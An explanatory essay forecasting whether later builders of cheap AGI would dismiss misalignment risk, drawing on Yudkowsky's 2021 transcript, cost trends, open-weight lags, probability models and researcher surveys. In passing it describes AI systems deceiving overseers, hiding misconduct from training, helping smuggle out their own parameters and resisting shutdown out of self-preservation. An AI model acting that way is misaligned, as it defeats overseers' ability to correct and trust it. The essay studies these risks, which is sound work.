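# Would later builders of cheap AGI still dismiss misalignment risk?

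## What is being forecast, and where does the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Few organisations can work at the leading edge of AI today, mostly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the price of any given level of ability tends to fall. If that holds for AGI, small firms, hobbyists, governments and criminals could one day build an AGI, or retrain one that somebody else built.

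Some people at the first AI companies worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The forecast is about whether later builders will treat misalignment as a serious possibility or dismiss it because they have never heard of it, disagree, or do not care.

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, put it at a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and both OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, wrote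 the same month that by some older definitions AGI was reached several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. The dispute changes the date of the forecast more than its content. If the definition is loose, the first later builders are already at work and their present habits are direct evidence, whereas under a strict definition those habits are only a guide to what their successors might do.

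Many later builders will start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release.

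### Misuse is a different problem

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from misuse by asking who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user: a hacker has an AI system help attack a power station, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers good enough to survive human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong. (They set plain mistakes apart from both. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.)

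Misuse and misalignment therefore need different remedies. Against misuse, a developer tests whether the model has dangerous abilities, trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users and protects the parameters from theft. Against misalignment, the developer needs ways to judge work that people cannot easily check, training that still works in unfamiliar situations, and safeguards like those a company uses against an untrusted employee. The remedies overlap somewhat, since monitoring and access controls help against both. Shah and colleagues also point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its parameters.

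The distinction matters because much of the public evidence about newer developers concerns misuse, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon or how easily someone can remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use and loss of control separately, and its objection to open-weight models is that they make misuse harder to prevent and trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists open-weight misuse and loss of control as separate priorities. Tse and colleagues go further and leave loss of control out of their catalogue of open-weight risks, saying that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. Although their thresholds for unacceptable outcomes include loss of control, a developer could work through the whole catalogue without asking whether its own model was misaligned.

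A firm that skips the familiar misuse tests probably skips misalignment tests too, since those are harder and fewer customers ask for them. But guarding against misuse is much weaker evidence that a firm takes misalignment seriously. Refusals protect a company from lawsuits and bad headlines, so it may invest heavily in them and give no thought to misalignment. And a hobbyist who strips out the refusals generally wants a model that obeys, and may still be quite worried about one that doesn't. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) even argues for a tradeoff between the two risks, in which many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse because an AGI that reliably serves its operator will also serve a bad one.

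### The 2021 exchange

The question in its present form goes back to a text chat in September 2021, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, with most of the guests anonymous.

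One guest asked whether his pessimism had technical or social causes. He said the causes were technical, because a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. A guest asked why they couldn't, if they had an AGI that served its users. The guest thought that "nobody actually wants an unaligned AGI" and that people who would build one do not foresee the consequences. Those people want the benefits of automated intelligence, the guest argued, so anyone who can supply those benefits can remove their reason to build one. The guest made an exception for people who want to kill everyone, and added that an aligned AGI could help stop whoever was left.

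Yudkowsky's first reply was that nobody could align a system powerful enough for that job in the time available. A guest then asked whether, if nobody wants an unaligned AGI, the reassurance fails only because people need too long to realise it. Yudkowsky answered that many people then working on AI would be eager to build such a system, because they would find it exciting or very profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. He expected DeepMind to get there first and someone else about a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. Then, in about two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook AI Research (the laboratory of the company now called Meta), home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He could not see how the world survives past that point.

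He was noticeably kinder to the leaders. In a preface he wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that his gloom concerned what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. His case rests on four premises:

1. AGI spreads from the first developer to others within months or a couple of years, by theft, leaks or independent work.
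2. For an extended period, builders have systems that they could make far more powerful just by adding computing power, but that nobody has aligned well enough for this to be safe.
3. Some of the people who get hold of such a system expect no disaster and see excitement or profit in turning it up.
4. One such builder is enough, because no earlier AGI is both safe and strong enough to stop it.

The guest's case runs as follows:

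1. Apart from a few people bent on destruction, nobody wants an AGI that acts against its builder.
2. Those who would build one anyway do so because they do not see where it leads.
3. What they want is the benefit of automation, and somebody with an aligned system could provide it.
4. So a warning together with a safe substitute removes the motive to build, and an aligned AGI can help to deal with the few who remain.

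The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both trace the danger to a mistaken belief, and Yudkowsky never claimed that Facebook or a spy agency would want a misaligned AGI. They disagree about whether anyone can correct that belief before the system runs. The guest's argument holds only if the warning arrives in time, the builder finds it credible, and the substitute is good enough that the builder gives up having its own system. That last condition is plausible for a firm that wants cheap automation, but much less so for an army that wants independence from foreign suppliers.

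Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part under his own name, similarly argued that nobody powerful wants to create unsafe AI, though they do want its capabilities. He also made explicit the guest's implicit point that the valuable uses of AI do not require unsafe behaviour, and he proposed hardware that would run only software with mathematically proven limits. Yudkowsky objected that what anyone can prove about huge arrays of numbers has no bearing on what the system is trying to do in the world. If he is right, good intentions are not enough, because a builder who wants a safe AGI has none to choose.

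Readers challenged the premise that one reckless builder is enough. One commenter doubted that a superhuman AGI in the hands of France, China or Facebook could take over the world unless it was exceedingly superhuman, and expected military officials to start worrying about a takeover as the prospect came closer. Another replied that most important people would be caught by surprise because they weren't thinking about AGI. That reply now looks wrong about attention to AGI, since Musser describes the term as steering trillions of dollars of investment. But an investor can think a lot about AGI without considering misalignment.

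In the transcript, Yudkowsky also imagines the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing the code for an AGI. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies. His prediction that somebody would go ahead even after others had refrained is compatible with caution being common among later builders, though how much the outcome then depends on the least careful of them is a matter of arithmetic.

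### Two neighbouring versions

A year and a half earlier, Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, had described a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought it especially likely under these conditions:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- progress depends on software more than on computing power;
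- the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is;
- organisations cannot keep software secret for long, whether through poor security or because outsiders resort to measures such as extortion.

In a related scenario, the safe AGI does come first but cannot protect the world against the unsafe ones that follow. Bergal based this on what was happening at the time, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, helped by strong norms of openness. Secrecy is now hardly an obstacle for any model whose developer publishes the parameters. Computing power still is, and Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much hardware and expertise that only well-resourced groups can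 do it.

This scenario could happen even if no builder dismissed misalignment risk. If making AGI safe is much harder than making it capable, a frightened and conscientious builder can still produce an unsafe one. Convincing builders of the risk would help only to the extent that it led them to wait or buy outside help.

The comments under Bergal's post contain an early version of the whole argument. One reader thought the scenario unlikely because a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of those few probably will, after which things will very quickly get much better or much worse. Another suggested that perhaps one capable actor in a hundred would go on to build an unaligned AGI, given laws, alarming accidents, safety research and ordinary human aversion to risk. A third was sceptical, having talked to two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal.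 One said it was morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies" to build it. The commenter conceded that two people are too few to generalise from, but their views fit badly with the idea that every dangerous builder simply lacks information.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided companies and governments into cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hoped the cautious actors would always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. This division works well for thinking about a race but is too coarse for a forecast about attitudes, because "incautious" covers a student who has never heard of misalignment,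 an executive who thinks it is nonsense and a general who fears it but goes ahead anyway.

### Knowing, believing and acting

Those three people need separate treatment, so the forecast is divided into three questions. Does the builder know of the risk and have some idea of how to test for it? Does the builder believe that misalignment could happen with this system? Does the builder act on the risk, by spending money or time, giving up some performance, or holding the system back?

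A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. An engineer at a start-up may have read the arguments for years and still regard them as science fiction. A government may fully accept its advisers' warnings and still proceed because it expects a rival to finish first. One commenter on Yudkowsky's transcript anticipated the second case, remarking that an external threat leaves less time to worry about an internal one.

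A builder can also take precautions without believing in the risk. A small firm might sell AI agents to a bank that won't sign without a report on whether the agents deceive their supervisors. The firm pays for the tests but thinks they are silly, and would drop them if the bank stopped asking. It dismisses misalignment risk but is still safer than a worried competitor that tests nothing. The government in the other example is harder to classify. If it takes serious precautions while it races, it is not dismissing the risk, however dangerous its choice. If it takes none, its belief makes no practical difference, and it is better described as indifferent.

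The distinction affects what could change the outcome. Information may be enough for a builder who has never heard of misalignment. A builder who has heard of it and disagrees needs evidence, probably a convincing demonstration or an accident. If a builder believes the risk is real but does not care, or feels unable to stop, only outside pressure from a law, insurer or treaty is likely to matter. Belief and action also have to be assessed separately, using surveys of developers for belief and published test results for action.

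### Four kinds of later builder

Small firms are the easiest to observe because they have customers, staff and usually a public record. They would still be dismissing misalignment risk if, some years after AGI became affordable, they commonly tested a system's abilities and refusals before release but not whether it deceives its overseers or evades their control, and if nobody at the firm could name a result that would delay a release. Neither a published policy nor a system's good behaviour in ordinary use would show whether a firm dismisses the risk. Karnofsky warned that a company can train away the misconduct it sees, and so make the system fit to sell, while unwittingly teaching it to hide the rest.

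Open-weight communities are loose networks of people who publish, modify and share downloadable models. No one person decides for them, so their attitude has to be judged by which versions become popular. It would count as dismissal if the most widely used variants of an AGI-level model came from people who had retrained it and checked only its benchmark scores, and users did not mind. Removing refusals would not count by itself. People who retrain a model may also not know that they have weakened its safety training, since Tse and colleagues report that retraining on harmless, commonly used data can do this unintentionally.

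States include armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as civilian ministries, and they may steal or commission an AGI instead of developing it. It would be a telling sign that a state dismissed misalignment risk if no official in its programme had both the duty to look for misalignment and the authority to halt the work, or if the government discussed loss of control only as a defect of its rivals' systems. Much of this would be secret, so outsiders would have to rely on budgets, procurement rules, leaks and accidents. A lack of visible precautions would be weak evidence that none existed.

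Criminal groups have an interest in an AGI that does what they tell it, and they are the clearest example of the difference between misuse and misalignment. If a gang uses an AGI for fraud, the system is doing what the gang intends, so the fraud doesn't show whether the gang takes misalignment risk seriously. A gang would show dismissal if it took care to hide from the police but did nothing to check or limit what the system might do against the gang itself. Evidence of this would have to come from seized machines, intercepted messages or defectors.

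## How many later builders would there be, and how much depends on the least careful?

The number of later builders depends first on the cost of training a model to a given level of ability, which has been falling for years. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. The cost fell because chips did more calculations per dollar and researchers found methods that needed fewer calculations for the same result.

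Pilz and colleagues combine the two causes in one formula. If a developer invests *i* dollars in a training run, hardware prices determine how many calculations the money buys, *h(i)*, and the developer's algorithms determine how well the finished system performs, *a(h(i))*. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, including for the developers who already spend the most (the performance effect).

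They describe how a large investor reaches a new ability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then, the improvements that let the individual reach it have also taken the large investor well beyond it. Cheap AGI would therefore put a hobbyist where the leading laboratories were some years earlier.

Forecasts of large training runs also show many models passing a fixed size but few coming close to the largest. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 calculations to train as of April 2025, including two above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. But in their median forecast, only 14 to 16 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

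Those figures count models, and one company can release many. If each developer released five, the median forecast of 165 models above the lower line would mean 33 developers. The forecast also leaves out unreleased models, including any that a state or criminal group keeps to itself.

The leaders' advantage is larger than the formula implies because they keep raising their spending. *Our latest work*, a running list from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The leaders have also stopped publishing their best methods. Pilz and colleagues say these methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery.

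Algorithmic improvements also seem to favour large training runs. An earlier estimate was that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other published innovations brought the total to less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run. A builder with little computing power has therefore probably gained far less than 22,000-fold. However, their test models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about large runs are extrapolations.

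### The price of training and the price of use

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from Yudkowsky's institute on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The low figure covers only the first stage of training, on data up to 2023. The high figure covers more recent models and includes everything that helps a follower catch up, such as learning from existing models. That figure also depends heavily on the method of averaging, since the median of the same data is a factor of about 16.

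Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared what it cost to run standard tests on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of using a finished model that reached a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

Low running costs do not by themselves create builders and may reduce their number, in line with the guest's argument in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat. A firm that can rent a capable system for a few dollars has little reason to spend millions building its own. But low running costs also help anyone who already has a model to run many copies of it, so they affect how much harm a careless builder's system could do.

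Suppose the first AGI takes a $1 billion training run, a figure chosen only for illustration. If training costs fall threefold a year, the same run would cost $10 million after about 4.2 years. If they fall tenfold a year, it would reach that price in 2 years, and at Barnett's upper figure in just over 13 months. A well-funded start-up or a small state could afford $10 million. The cost would fall to $100,000, which a group of enthusiasts might pay, after 8.4 years at the threefold rate or 4 years at the tenfold rate.

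These times are probably too short for a builder who works alone, because a training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. By then, the first developer could also buy a run that is effectively a hundred times as large with the same $1 billion budget.

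### Ways around the training bill

How long builders must wait to retrain an open-weight model, instead of starting from scratch, depends on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match a leading system's ability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general ability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

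More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a closed model had first reached them. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177. Raschka adds that companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best systems in existence.

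The lag also looks longer on hacking, which matters more for a system's ability to cause harm than general test scores do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found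 a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The tests differ, so these figures do not establish that the gap has widened again.

Most people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 cannot run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article on research by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end chips, or 64 or more in the configuration Mozilla lists. Hobbyists have to use smaller models and wait longer for the same capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the leading systems within a year or less.

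Builders can also save computing power by training their own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions, a technique loosely called distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that this cuts the necessary computing power several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

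But smaller copies lose more of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, a copy with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. The owner of the stronger model can also prevent copying by keeping its best systems for itself or chosen customers.

Theft is the only route that leads directly to a system its developer never released, and it avoids both the cost of training and the wait. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Barnett points out that the parameters of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that once a model exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a thief needs only enough to run it.

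These shortcuts all require somebody else to have built a capable system first. For the first few years after AGI arrives, the number of later builders will probably depend more on whether the first owners publish or lose their models' parameters than on how fast training costs fall. An open release could produce later builders within months, whereas the illustrative run would take two years to fall to $10 million even if costs dropped tenfold each year. Release policies are hard to predict. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but has since moved towards closed ones, while several Chinese companies moved towards open models after DeepSeek-R1.

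### The chance of at least one

Suppose each of *N* builders has the same chance *p* of being careless, meaning that they dismiss misalignment risk and go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them are careful is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 2%, that chance is 18% for ten builders and 64% for fifty.

| Assumption about carelessness | 10 builders | 50 builders | 200 builders |
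|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.2% each, independent | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% each with probability one fifth, otherwise zero | 13% | 20% | 20% |

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, used this kind of reasoning in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. He wrote that if fifty random large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. He called this a weak claim, meaning that believing it takes very little pessimism about people. According to the formula, he is right. The claim is more likely true than false once each company's chance of going ahead reaches 1.4%, and it is 95% likely when that chance is about 6%. To keep the danger below 10% with fifty companies, all but about one company in 475 would have to be careful, and no industry could count on that.

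The formula assumes independence, but builders read the same research, use the same tools, fall under the same laws and often start from the same open-weight model. The last row of the table shows the effect of such shared influences, assuming a one-in-five chance that something makes every builder 10% likely to be careless, and that otherwise nobody is. Each builder's overall chance of being careless is still 2%, but the chance of at least one careless builder among fifty is only 20%, because carelessness occurs only in that one-in-five scenario. In that scenario, the expected number of careless builders is five, compared with one if builders were independent.

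Builders could share an error as well as a safeguard. One commenter under Bensinger's post insisted that training models on human approval had already solved alignment, and that this was mathematics and not opinion. If a belief like that became standard among people who retrain models, it would affect dozens of builders at once. A frightening accident or a strict law could instead make them all more careful.

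Stefan Schubert objected to Bensinger that whether AGI ends in ruin depends on how society responds, and that because nobody knows how it will respond, one shouldn't be confident of ruin. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was among his main reasons for hope, but thought the response would have to be far better than anything civilisation had managed before. Society's response is the largest cause that all the builders share. Someone who thinks it could plausibly push *p* close to zero for all of them should put the chance of a careless builder well below 64%, even with the same average *p*.

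Builders also differ in how careful they are. Suppose that forty of the fifty each have a 0.5% chance of being careless and the other ten each have an 8% chance. The average is again 2%, and the chance that at least one is careless is still 64%. If a law made the ten perfectly careful, that chance would fall to 18%, but making the forty perfectly careful would only lower it to 57%. Raising the general standard of caution therefore does much less than reaching the few least careful builders, who are likely to be the hardest to find.

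### Who chooses to build

So far we have assumed that the fifty builders are a random sample, but organisations choose whether to build. Suppose 100 organisations could afford to build an AGI, and 20 of them dismiss misalignment risk while 80 take it seriously. If 90% of those 80 decide not to build and all 20 dismissers go ahead, there are 28 builders. Of these, 71% dismiss the risk, compared with 20% of the potential builders.

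The result depends on how strongly worry discourages people from building. If only half of the worried organisations held back, dismissers would make up a third of the builders. Some dismissers will also have no interest in building, which would lower their share. Still, a survey of everyone who works in AI could make later builders look more careful than they would be, because it would include worried people who choose not to build. A campaign for caution that persuades worried people to stay out would reduce the total number of builders but raise the share of dismissers among those who remain.

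With many builders, harm can result even if none of them is careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share a good aim, each can take some irreversible step alone, and each judges the step's value with some error. The step happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person. Suppose that switching on a certain system would do harm, worth −1 on some scale, and that the builders' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single builder has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the step worthwhile. With ten builders, the chance that at least one does is 82%.

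Their remedy is for each person to give weight to the others' judgement instead of acting on a private estimate alone. In Yudkowsky's imagined case of the stolen code, France would ask why China and Russia had both decided not to run it. The remedy works only if builders know about each other. A spy agency that has stolen a model in secret, or a gang working from a seized server, would not learn that ten others had looked at the same system and decided not to run it. The remedy also wouldn't stop a builder who doesn't care whether the others are right.

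The more extra effort safety takes, the more tempting it is to go ahead without it. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many players might try to build without the extra 10%. Money would hardly be the obstacle. On a $10 million run the extra is $1 million, and if training costs fall threefold a year, a builder could save that much by waiting about a month. If they fall tenfold, the wait would be 15 days. So a builder who skipped the precaution would be doing it out of hurry, ignorance or disbelief. But many builders are in a hurry, and Karnofsky's worry applies even if the typical builder would take the precaution. Safety might also take far more than an extra 10%, or, as Yudkowsky believes, nobody may know how to make a system safe.

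### Would one be enough?

A careless builder causes a catastrophe only if its system is misaligned, which carelessness makes more likely but not certain, and the system overcomes whatever better-resourced and safer developers can put in its way. If *p* is the chance that a builder is careless and *q* is the chance that a careless builder's system meets both conditions, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of *N* independent builders is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*. With fifty builders and *p* at 2%, that chance is 64% if *q* is 100%, 10% if *q* is 10%, and 1% if *q* is 1%. Little therefore follows from the fifty-company claim without an estimate of *q*. Bensinger concedes this in his title, which rests the case for ruin on how hard alignment and deployment are and not on how people behave.

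The argument for a low *q* follows from the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter most of the dangerous abilities first and to have time to prepare. These investors could use their stronger models to find security holes before weaker models exploit them. Even where their models are no better, they can run more copies. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing should have a large advantage over someone with a $10 million training run. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can act.

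The size of that advantage depends on how the builder got its system. A builder who trained from scratch on a small budget might be years behind the leader, while one who retrained open weights might be a few months behind. A builder who stole the leader's system could match it on the day of the theft, but would still have fewer chips.

In some fields, a lead does not help much. Pilz and colleagues give biology as an example, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. They also expect a lead to shrink wherever performance hits a ceiling, as it did long ago for programs that read handwritten digits. If extra intelligence stops bringing extra power at some level above AGI, later builders will eventually reach that level too.

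Software security offers some direct evidence on whether a trailing model can beat defenders who have a better one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, but the attacks worked because the fixes had not yet reached users. The test showed what a person could do with the model, and a misaligned system would face further obstacles, such as getting chips and avoiding notice. But the result counts against the idea that having the better model is enough to protect defenders.

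The balance between attack and defence is much the same for every builder, so *q* should not be treated as an independent chance for each one. If *q* is 10% because there is a one-in-ten chance that no defence works, the overall chance of catastrophe with fifty builders is about 6%, and it cannot exceed 10% with any number of builders. If instead defence usually works but occasionally fails, each new careless builder raises the overall chance, which keeps rising as costs fall. The defenders' own systems must also be aligned, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could achieve in time.

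## How common is dismissal among AI developers today, and what explains it?

The calculations above assumed a share of careless builders. Nobody has measured that share, but several groups have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risks. The answers are a rough starting point for forecasting what later builders will believe, but not how they will act.

Field (2025) studied dismissal most directly, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AGI and its risks. They then read a short passage and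 rated the statements again.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract says 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Field sorts these beliefs into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will be enough. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe. At least a fifth of the sample must be in both the 77% and the 43%, and so agreed with a statement from each cluster. Those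 answers are consistent, because someone can think that a danger deserves attention but gets too much of it.

### A top worry is not the only worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey, from University College London, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 respondents who wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Because the question asked only for each researcher's greatest worry, these figures don't show how many dismiss existential risk.

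The other 97% do not necessarily dismiss existential risk, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who gives misalignment a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster may still name misinformation, which is happening now. Similarly, only 4.0% named privacy, which doesn't mean that the other 96% dismiss it. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which is closer to the subject of this forecast than extinction is. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them. Some of the other answers do dismiss the risk, though. One respondent, whom the team counted under malicious use, wrote that a rogue superintelligence was no worry at all compared with people exploiting far more stupid AI.

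Researchers sound much more concerned when asked about the risk itself. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The highest figure came from the question about human inability to control advanced AI systems. The survey also described a concern of Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, that an advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who responded, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

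Direct questions have the opposite weakness, since they may prompt a worry that people didn't already have. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared doom. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that most researchers have no settled probability of catastrophe to report, and that they will write a number on a form but disregard the whole hypothesis in ordinary life. If so, a researcher who answers "5%" could build AI in the same way as one who answers zero.

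The estimate of dismissal therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Possible sign of dismissal | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Says that nothing about AI worries them | 1.4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Does not agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 23% | Field |
| Thinks we can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | Field |
| Gives extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance | 42% | Grace and colleagues |
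| Calls Russell's problem moderately important at most | 46% | Grace and colleagues |

The 23% figure comes closest to measuring dismissal as this forecast defines it, although it includes people who were neutral. People who find the subject silly may also be less likely to fill in a survey about it. A reasonable guess is that about a fifth of published researchers dismiss the risk outright, and that a larger group accepts it in principle but ranks it below other things. If each builder independently had a one-in-five chance of dismissing the risk outright, a group of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one who did. Whether later builders would dismiss the risk depends on why people dismiss it now.

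### Lack of knowledge

Many researchers may simply never have met the argument. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a warehouse. The system can't run it after somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist, although nobody gave it survival as a goal. This is the standard reply to people who put their trust in the off switch. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is wrong by the paper's own figures: 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, so 37% knew at least a little.)

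Respondents less familiar with the research tended to worry less. Field found that 15% of those with a fair knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn a bad system off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

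The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The 15% above represents three or four people. Safety researchers strengthen the correlation because they know the vocabulary and tend to be worried, and people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI systems, far more than had a fair knowledge of the term "instrumental convergence".

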